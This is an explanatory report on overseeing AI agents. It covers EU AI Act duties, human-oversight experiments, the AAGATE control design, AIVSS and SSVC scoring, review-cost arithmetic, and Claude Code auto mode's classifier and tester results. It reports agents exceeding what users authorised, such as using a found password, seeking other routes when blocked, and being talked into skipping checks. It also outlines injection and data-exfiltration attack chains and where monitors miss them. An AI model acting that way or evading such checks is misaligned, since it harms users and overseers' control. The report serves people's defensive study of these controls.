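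The shop in the earlier example could add a rule about repeated photographs and restart its agent the same afternoon. But under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of an incident. This preserves evidence, though engineers will sometimes want to make an urgent repair first.

All the reporting deadlines depend on someone noticing the incident. A fatal accident is hard to miss, but each refusal from a biased scoring model looks ordinary on its own. A provider with poor monitoring may never become aware of the discrimination, so the fifteen-day reporting period would never start.

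### When the duties apply, and the missing standards

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73, but those articles concern only high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

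The duties apply to systems put on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. A company could release a credit-scoring product in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without meeting the duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal requirement, such as effective oversight, into specifications that an engineer can check. A provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement. In July 2026 the European Union acknowledged that the standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities were all behind schedule. It told the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" for products covered by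 both the AI Act and other safety laws, but set no date for finishing them.

The Commission's guidance has also been late. Its guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 and were still in draft that summer. Its guidance on incidents was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice announced only a draft, on 26 September. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply. A provider that wants to prepare earlier has to interpret the articles itself.

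### Does required oversight work?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse (Green, 2021). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they assume, without testing, that people can provide this oversight, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't. If the assumption is false, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without correcting them. The promise of a human check gives agencies a reason to adopt such algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

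In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that overseers have many cases to review and little time, which is part of the problem. He would shift the burden from individual overseers to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

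The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives two examples of successful oversight, drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger and British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. To address this, the article proposes compulsory testing of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, also supports compulsory testing and adds that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails its test.

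Researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, studied lending and consider human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, an applicant who has just returned from two years abroad may have a thin credit record for reasons that a loan officer would understand at once. This is a good argument for sending unusual cases to a person, but it does not show that the same person would catch errors in a long queue of routine ones.

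The structure of the Act also weakens Green's charge that oversight excuses flawed systems. Oversight is one duty among several, aimed especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the others. If the final guidelines keep the draft's position, adding a person will not exempt a provider from risk management, logging or monitoring. This doesn't address Green's main complaint, because the Act still counts human oversight as a protection without requiring a test of whether the overseers catch mistakes.

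*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods for testing human oversight, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists. To learn whether anyone would press it in time, a bank could insert fifty deliberately wrong recommendations into its employees' normal work and calculate a miss rate from the number they accept.

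### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has run a large experiment on human oversight of AI-supported decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to simulate work. Each also received a small loan, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much to pay back, to simulate borrowing.

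The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how the model rated each characteristic. This group therefore had much of what Article 14 requires, including a warning, an explanation and the freedom to override the advice.

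The warning made no measurable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Those who decided alone tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With fair advice, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. Participants advised by the generic models, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and against Italians.

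The overseers did not follow either kind of model closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The overseers therefore lost much of the benefit of good advice and still failed to prevent some of the harm from bad advice.

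The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot directly compare overseen decisions with the AI's own. Participants followed the generic models only loosely, so their choices were probably less biased than the models' own would have been. Oversight may have reduced the discrimination without preventing it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, note that few studies still compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

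The setting was also artificial. Participants earned about five euros on average, nobody lost a real job or loan, and the pay rewarded picking strong performers, not being fair. A loan officer whose employer could be fined might take more care. But real employers also reward performance, and in 13 follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to override it but doesn't specify when they should.

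The results support the first half of Green's argument, that people often fail to correct a flawed system even when told about the flaw. An experiment on individual choices cannot settle the second half, that agencies adopt bad algorithms because a human check makes them look safe, since that is a claim about how institutions behave. The European Commission (2025) has itself concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

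### How the Act differs from a voluntary framework

An organization that uses the NIST framework sets its own risk tolerance and decides how dangerous its agent is. Under the AI Act, legislators have made the initial decision by listing high-risk uses. The provider still judges whether its product fits the list or qualifies for the exemption, but an authority can check its reasoning. The Commission can add uses without a new law. When it does, it must consider how autonomous a system is, whether a person can override it and how easily the outcome can be reversed. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so a general rule for coding agents would probably need new legislation.

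The AI Act also has stricter documentation rules. NIST recommends documenting risks, tests and decisions, but the organisation chooses how much to write down. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that includes its monitoring plan, and must keep the logs under its control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists further steps, including a conformity assessment before release, a signed declaration and the CE mark. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a failure, but a complete file is not evidence that the overseers were paying attention.

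The largest difference from the NIST framework is in the consequences of failure. An organisation that misses a target in its NIST profile can revise the target, whereas a provider under the Act must report a serious incident and correct the fault, and an authority can have the system withdrawn from the market. Breaches of the main high-risk duties carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, can also impose daily penalties until a company complies.

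## A published design that combines the controls, and the arithmetic of when to ask a person

Neither the NIST framework nor the AI Act specifies how to connect a risk score to a sandbox, or what should happen in the seconds after an agent misbehaves. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a design meant to fill this gap. The Agentic AI Governance Assurance & Trust Engine (AAGATE) is open-source software that runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs in separate containers.

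AAGATE follows the four NIST functions. It covers Map by keeping a register of agents and sending all their outside actions through one exit. It covers Measure with risk scoring, and Manage with a kill switch and a second agent that checks the first one's plans. It covers Govern by running only software with a verified signature and keeping records that are hard to alter.

### One tool call, step by step

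Suppose the shop ran its refund agent on AAGATE, and a dishonest customer persuaded the agent to refund a $900 laptop without looking up the order. The agent cannot contact the payment company directly, so it puts a request in a queue, and the Tool-Gateway component picks it up. Network rules block every other route out.

If the shop has classed the agent as high-risk, a "shadow monitor" re-examines the refund before it happens. The monitor is a second agent that uses a different model in a separate container, so a message that misleads the first agent may not mislead the monitor. But both agents use language models, so a persuasive enough message could mislead both.

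The gateway applies fixed checks, including a list of permitted actions and a limit on how often the agent may act. The refund passes, so the gateway issues it using a short-lived credential that covers only this action, then logs the request and the response.

A compliance agent checks the gateway's events against the shop's rules. Some rules are code, while a language model judges matters such as whether a message leaks personal data. A language model also translates laws and company policies into the coded rules, so an error could go unnoticed until somebody reads the code.

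Meanwhile, a behaviour profiler compares the refund with the agent's history. One of its methods, a Markov chain, estimates how likely one step is to follow another. If the agent looked up the order before 99% of its past refunds, a refund without a lookup is unusual.

The central controller turns these signals into a risk score, then uses a decision tree to choose a response based on the score and its context. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a high-risk agent's misuse of a tool scores 8.7 out of 10, and the controller isolates the agent, revokes its credentials and opens a top-priority incident. In another, an anomaly in the software supply chain scores 5.0, and the controller only tracks it, arranges a patch and notifies the owner. If the shadow monitor raises a critical alert, the controller immediately cuts all the agent's outside connections.

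Finally, the system updates its rules. The shop might require an order lookup before every refund, and the gateway would then refuse the next such attempt before any money moved.

AAGATE largely scores the risk of events that the gateway has already logged, whereas the software in the shop example scored each refund before paying it. AAGATE's score therefore mostly determines what happens to the agent next, and the gateway's fixed checks and the shadow monitor have to stop the first bad refund.

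The division of responsibilities also has a weakness. Security staff handle rule signing and rule changes, but the table of roles makes the controller, itself an AI agent, responsible for the thresholds of its own kill switch and for the points where a person must approve, with executives accountable. This is close to the problem raised in Stanford Law School's critique, so people should set those thresholds instead.

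### How AIVSS scores a flaw

The scores of 8.7 and 5.0 come from the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the software security foundation OWASP. AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It adds an "uplift" for features of an agent that could make the same flaw more dangerous. Version 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced on March 19, 2026, uses two equations:

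uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. An assessor rates each 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy gets 0 if a person approves every action and 1 if the agent acts alone in a live system, so adding an approval gate lowers the score.

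The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually talks a long-running assistant into a different goal, and it starts giving inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, a working exploit exists and the controls are weak. By hand:

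1. The gap to the top of the scale is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
2. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
3. The total is (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

A score of 7.1 is High. Most of it comes from the agent's design, so OWASP advises limiting the agent before patching the flaw. If the operator erased the assistant's memory between sessions and stopped it from changing its own goals, the factors would add up to 5.0 and the score would drop to 5.9, which is Medium.

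AAGATE cites an older version, 0.5, in which OWASP averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the ten factors and then applied the threat multiplier. The two versions can give very different results.

| Flaw | CVSS | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misuses its tools | 9.4 | 8.7 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| An attacker plants code in a software library | 9.3 | 5.0 (Medium) | 9.7 (Critical) |
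| An insider poisons an agent's memory | 5.8 | 5.7 (Medium) | 8.9 (High) |
| An attacker shifts an agent's goal | 2.1 | 3.0 (Low) | 7.1 (High) |

The planted code gives an attacker complete control of the host computer. Version 0.5 rated it Medium because the agent's features barely mattered to the attack, so they scored low, and the formula averaged that low score with the flaw's high CVSS score. An operator who followed AAGATE's example would therefore have tracked and patched the flaw without isolating anything. In version 0.8, the score cannot fall below the CVSS score unless the operator has some mitigation in place. OWASP also raised the factor total for this case from 1.0 to 6.5, but the new formula gives 9.4 even with the old total.

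In the new version, OWASP rates seven of its ten worked examples Critical and the other three High, assuming weak controls in every case. It tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the scale would barely help a team decide which of the seven to fix first.

The mitigation factor creates the opposite problem. With strong controls, no score can exceed 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. So an assessor who accepts a team's word that its controls are strong removes every flaw, including the takeover, from the top two bands. To prevent this, OWASP reserves the factor for controls that the operator has validated and can enforce consistently. It also describes 0.67 as provisional and needing to be calibrated with real data.

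An AIVSS score measures the severity of a flaw, not the chance that one action is fraudulent, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular refund should wait for approval. A score of 8 also does not mean twice the harm of a score of 4. OWASP recommends using the scores before release, when a committee classes each agent as high, moderate or low risk and decides how much testing and human oversight it needs.

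### How a decision tree chooses the response

AAGATE borrows its decision tree from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that helps organisations decide which software flaws to deal with first. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* page. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers determines the response.

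The version in the guide from CISA (2022) has four questions:

- Is there a public method of exploiting the flaw, or evidence that attackers are using one?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control of the software?
- Would the effect on essential functions and public well-being be low, medium or high?

The 36 possible combinations of answers lead to four responses. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. "Act" also involves the organisation's leaders, who should make sure staff fix the flaw as soon as possible.

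Suppose someone publishes a message that makes refund agents skip the order lookup. The shop's analyst records a public method, an attack that is easy to automate, partial control and a low effect on the public. The result is Track. A week later, staff find that forty customers have used the message. Changing the first answer to active exploitation is enough to raise the response to Attend. In AIVSS, the same news would raise the threat multiplier from 0.97 to 1.00 and the goal-shifting example's score only from 7.1 to 7.2.

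AAGATE's controller combines the AIVSS score with ratings for exploitation and impact, whereas CISA's tree uses no numerical score. Huang and colleagues give only the two examples above, without a full tree or cut-off scores, so an organization would have to write its own rules, such as suspending the agent's credential if the score is at least 7 and attackers are actively exploiting the flaw. SSVC allows for this. *Using SSVC*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives guidance on adapting the trees and expresses decisions as similar if-then rules.

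The difference in speed is harder to handle. SSVC helps people decide how soon to patch software, and CISA tells analysts who lack an answer to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. AAGATE's kill switch is meant to work in milliseconds, so software has to answer the questions instead of an analyst. If the software stops the shop's agent by mistake, refunds might be delayed for an afternoon, which is less harmful than leaving a hijacked agent running. For an agent that controls a water supply, cutting the connection could itself be dangerous.

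### When a review is worth its cost

AAGATE sends "critical" decisions to a person, but Huang and colleagues do not define the term. A simple calculation can help an operator decide which actions should wait. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that an action is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- h is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, or one minus the reviewer's miss rate.
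- c is the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, the operator pays c and still suffers the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − h). Review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × L × h > c

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. One payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.002), a wrong payment costs 5,000 dollars, and a review takes 4 dollars' worth of an employee's time. Without review, the expected loss is 10 dollars per payment. A reviewer who catches half the wrong payments saves an average of 5 dollars per review, so the review is worth its cost.

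In one measurement, people approving a coding agent's commands had a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, reviewing an invoice would save $1.36 and cost $4. The reviewer has to catch at least 40% of wrong payments for the company to break even.

With a weak reviewer, the company would do better to contain the agent. Limiting the agent's credential to 500 dollars per payment cuts the expected loss per payment from 10 dollars to 1 dollar without human review. Even a perfect reviewer could then save only 1 dollar more, so the approval gate would no longer be worth its 4-dollar cost. The company would need another way to pay larger invoices.

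Blocking is the better choice when an action is worth little. If letting the agent pay new suppliers saves 3 dollars in staff time per payment but carries an expected loss of 10 dollars, the company should not let the agent make those payments at all.

Risk scoring can make even a weak reviewer worth paying, because it raises p among the actions that reach the queue. Say the agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and the scoring rules hold 1,000 payments, including 16 of the wrong ones. The expected loss per held payment is now 80 dollars. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong payments in the queue saves 10.88 dollars per review, well above the cost. But this reviewer would catch only about 2 of the 20 wrong payments, and the company would still lose about 89,000 of the 100,000 dollars at stake. If that leaves the agent too dangerous to run, the company still has to block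 or contain it, even though each review is worth its cost.

The same calculation helps the shop decide how strict its scoring rules should be. Its employee read 65 held requests and caught 14 frauds of up to 900 dollars each, a saving of up to 194 dollars per review. The 935 requests that the rules passed contained 4 frauds, or at most 3.85 dollars of fraud per request. If a review costs 4 dollars, reading all of them would cost more than it saved, even if the employee caught every fraud. The shop should still read a sample to estimate the rules' miss rate.

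### What the calculation leaves out

The rule ignores good actions that a reviewer refuses by mistake. Suppose the reviewer who catches half the wrong invoice payments also refuses 3% of the correct ones, and each of these refusals costs 50 dollars in late fees and phone calls. That adds about 1.50 dollars to the cost of each review, so the company would spend 5.50 dollars per review to save 5 dollars.

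The rule also treats the catch rate, h, as fixed. Approval fatigue lowers h as the queue grows, so a calculation based on a reviewer's first twenty requests may not hold for the next thousand.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 million dollars has an expected loss of 20 dollars. With a 13.6% catch rate, a review would save 2.72 dollars on average, which is too little to justify one under the rule. A company that such a loss would bankrupt has good reason to review anyway, since it would not survive long enough for the average to matter. A year of logs is also not enough to estimate a one-in-a-million probability. If the harm falls on other people, the operator also has to decide how to include it in L, which is difficult when the harm is an injury or a death.

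The calculation may also miss harm that comes from several steps together. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) give an example in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a paper on a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. An attacker writes a support ticket that tells an AI support agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouse, compress them and upload them to an outside address for "analysis". Reading a ticket, fetching logs and uploading a file can each be routine, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time could approve all three.

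This can happen without an attacker. Errico and colleagues describe agents that make well-formed calls and follow the available policies, but combine tools in ways that disclose private data. An agent may also look for another route when a control blocks its first attempt.

A reviewer who sees the preceding steps has a better chance of spotting the pattern. AAGATE's behaviour profiler might also catch it, but only if the sequence is unusual for that agent. Removing one of the steps is more reliable. For example, the company could bar an agent from sending files outside if that agent reads both strangers' messages and private data.

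### Amazon's three tiers

An operator who cannot estimate p or h can sort actions by their consequences instead. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. The shop examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Tier | Actions | What the agent does | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | Proceeds alone | Adds a note to an order |
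| Notify | Medium-risk | Proceeds and informs the operator | Refunds a 12-dollar phone case |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | Waits for a person | Refunds a 900-dollar laptop |

This is looser than the other AWS baseline described earlier, in which one reviewer approves each low-risk change. The notify tier is useful only if someone reads the notice while the action can still be undone.

As in AAGATE, a gateway enforces the rules before the agent acts, so the agent cannot get a lower tier by arguing for one. An automatic filter removes clear policy violations before they reach a person. This saves reviewers time but leaves them with the ambiguous cases, so they may catch a smaller share of the harmful actions they see.

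The tiers handle rare disasters better than the calculation does, because a severe enough consequence puts an action in the approve tier however unlikely the harm is. They work less well for trivial actions that nobody can undo. The shop cannot unsend a delivery notice, so a literal reading of the tiers would require an employee to approve every one. If one notice in 500 is wrong and each mistake costs 5 dollars, the expected loss is one cent per notice.

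The approve tier also relies on good reviewers, and nothing in the scheme tests them. AWS recommends logging each decision with the reviewer's name and reasons, and monitoring the length of the queue. An operator could use these records to notice a reviewer who approves everything, but could not calculate the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch without also knowing which approved actions were harmful.

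### The gaps in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit has many of the same functions as AAGATE. It includes policy rules, approval workflows that can require several people, kill switches and software that looks for abnormal agent behavior. Microsoft rated the toolkit against 19 parts of the NIST framework in its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026), and judged 12 fully addressed, 7 partially addressed and none missing.

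Microsoft says this is a self-assessment, not an audit. The assessment's 19 "subcategories" are NIST's broader categories, so it is less detailed than it sounds. A category could get full marks even if several parts of it are missing.

The list of gaps is more informative than the marks. Microsoft gives high priority to adding tests for bias and fairness, and tools for managing people's consent and their requests for their data. The toolkit also has no process for evaluating the underlying model's accuracy and no way to check whether its own measurements are effective. Without that check, an operator could rely for months on a dashboard that shows few problems while the detector behind it misses most of the harmful actions.

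Continuous monitoring also has a gap, because the toolkit keeps its record of each agent's normal behaviour in temporary memory and loses it when the session ends. An agent that restarts every morning would begin each day with no history for comparison. Microsoft lists this as a medium-priority gap but still marks the category for tracking risks as fully addressed.

The toolkit also lacks a cost-benefit model. Microsoft measured how much the controls slow an agent down (a median of about a tenth of a millisecond for a full check) but did not estimate the losses the controls prevent. An operator deciding which actions need human approval would still have to find p, L and h independently.

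### Is there evidence that these designs reduce harm?

There is very little evidence so far that AAGATE works. Huang and colleagues show screenshots of a prototype but report no test of how many attacks it stops or how often its kill switch cuts off a healthy agent. Huang also announced the new version of AIVSS, and three of AAGATE's extra safeguards come from earlier papers by members of the same team, so their choice of components is not an independent endorsement.

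The AIVSS factor ratings are based on expert judgement, and AWS offers its tiers as engineering advice without reporting results. CISA reports that SSVC has helped it prioritise its response to software flaws, but evidence from patching doesn't show whether SSVC helps control agents.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) goes further with a related design. Ordinary code enforces fixed permissions and lists of forbidden commands, because one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another. When Madatha deliberately introduced violations, each mechanism enforced its rule. The tests were small, and Madatha left the effect on developers' work to future research.

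These tests show that the software enforces its rules. If a forbidden command would have deleted a database, blocking it prevents harm. But the tests cannot show how many dangerous commands are missing from the forbidden list, or how much useful work the rules block.

There seems to be room for improvement. Madatha also examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public software projects and found that fewer than 1% declared limits on what the agent could do, compared with about a third of the surveyed files for automated build processes. The comparison is tentative because the method for detecting these declarations was fragile and a project may set limits elsewhere.

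A stronger test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the controls, include some known harmful actions, and measure both the damage done and the legitimate work the controls blocked. A company can run a small version of this test on its approval gate. The company that pays invoices could plant 100 wrong payments in the normal queue, with a safeguard to keep any from being paid. If its reviewers refused fewer than 40, a 4-dollar review would probably not be worth its cost.

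## Approving a coding agent's commands in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In early 2026 it asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected a much larger share, 39%, of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work.

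Anthropic reads the gap as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands if 10 in 10,000 were dangerous. Even an attentive user would also probably reject more plans than commands, because a user who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to improve.

Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts. Without an automated check, these users' commands would in practice have run unchecked.

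Outside research supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to failures in user review. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the command (some reports belong to both groups). Such reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely report commands they refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

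### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. It was optional in March and became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by late November. Sessions still start with manual approval for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

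Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and clean up some old branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's history.

The agent starts by reading the test. Reading and searching can't change anything, so these tools are on a fixed allowlist and run immediately. The developer's own rules also apply at this point, and may allow a code formatter, for example, or forbid a particular command. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the Python rules above, because matching commands would skip the check.

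Next the agent edits a source file in the project folder. Auto mode allows this without further review because the developer can inspect and undo the edit through version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. Sensitive files, including those that hold the agent's own settings, are exceptions.

Then the agent tries to delete four branches from the company's shared server. Auto mode sends this command to the classifier, a second language model that also reviews web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of helper agents. The classifier works in two stages:

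1. A fast filter answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately.
2. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. This is slower and costs more, so auto mode does it only for the actions that the filter stopped.

Anthropic gives a very similar case as an example of an action the classifier should block. The request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier's instructions are to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

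The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because they could sway the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier did worse on a test set of real mistakes when Anthropic left this material in. Removing the developer's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the developer had plainly asked for.

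Under this design, the classifier lacks some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a list or invented it. Since March, Anthropic has added some context, such as the project's standing instructions and a note on whether there is unsaved work before a command that would discard it. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions.

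When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It might list the four branches and ask which to delete. If the classifier gives no answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

Auto mode pauses and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Approving the action in the prompt restarts auto mode. The last safeguard is therefore the human attention that auto mode was built to replace. However, a prompt that follows three blocks deserves more care than the fiftieth routine prompt, and users may well give it more.

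In an unattended run, nobody is available to approve actions. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By late November, it still refused the blocked action but let the agent keep working. This helps when the classifier is blocking harmless steps by mistake, but it also means an agent can be blocked twenty times overnight without anyone looking at what it was trying to do, unless the operator has set up an alert.

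### The March results, and why most blocks are false alarms

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary calls from its own employees. The second contained 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by using a password it found. Anthropic collected these from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The third set was synthetic and contained invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

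| Test set | Actions | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from things the agent really tried to do. But it is about 9 misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the unnoticed ones were subtler, the classifier may miss more of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

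Because dangerous calls are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocked calls are harmless. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier blocks about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40, so only 8 of the 48 blocked calls, one in six, are dangerous. If just 1 call in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 41 calls, at most one of them dangerous.

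The same arithmetic explains why there is a second stage. The fast filter alone would block about 9 of the 10 dangerous calls, along with 849 harmless ones. The second stage lets roughly one more dangerous call through and removes about 809 false alarms. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to make one more attempt, which is much less harmful than refusing an honest customer a refund, so Anthropic could probably justify a stricter setting for the most destructive commands.

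The number of blocks is therefore a poor guide to the number of accidents prevented. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, one session in ten would contain a false alarm if each session had about 26 calls.

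### The test with 1,053 paid testers

The previous section suggested planting wrong payments in a queue to measure a reviewer's catch rate. Anthropic ran this kind of test with commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

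The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed level.

AWS had warned that constant requests lead to rubber-stamping but offered no measurements. This decline provides one, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

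Fatigue also explains fewer of the missed commands than the decline suggests. Even early in their sessions, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions might have raised the overall catch rate to only 17%. Testers also missed commands for some other reason, perhaps because they did not regard reading the prompts as part of the job or because they understood little of a line of shell code at a glance.

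### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The number of commands that both allowed, and the number that both blocked, can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
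| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 (937 + 6). Adding the person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That is one extra catch for about every 176 dangerous commands. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 commands to stop one that the classifier had missed. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly 490 hours. Under the review-cost rule in the previous section, this review would be worth its cost only where a single mistake could be extremely expensive.

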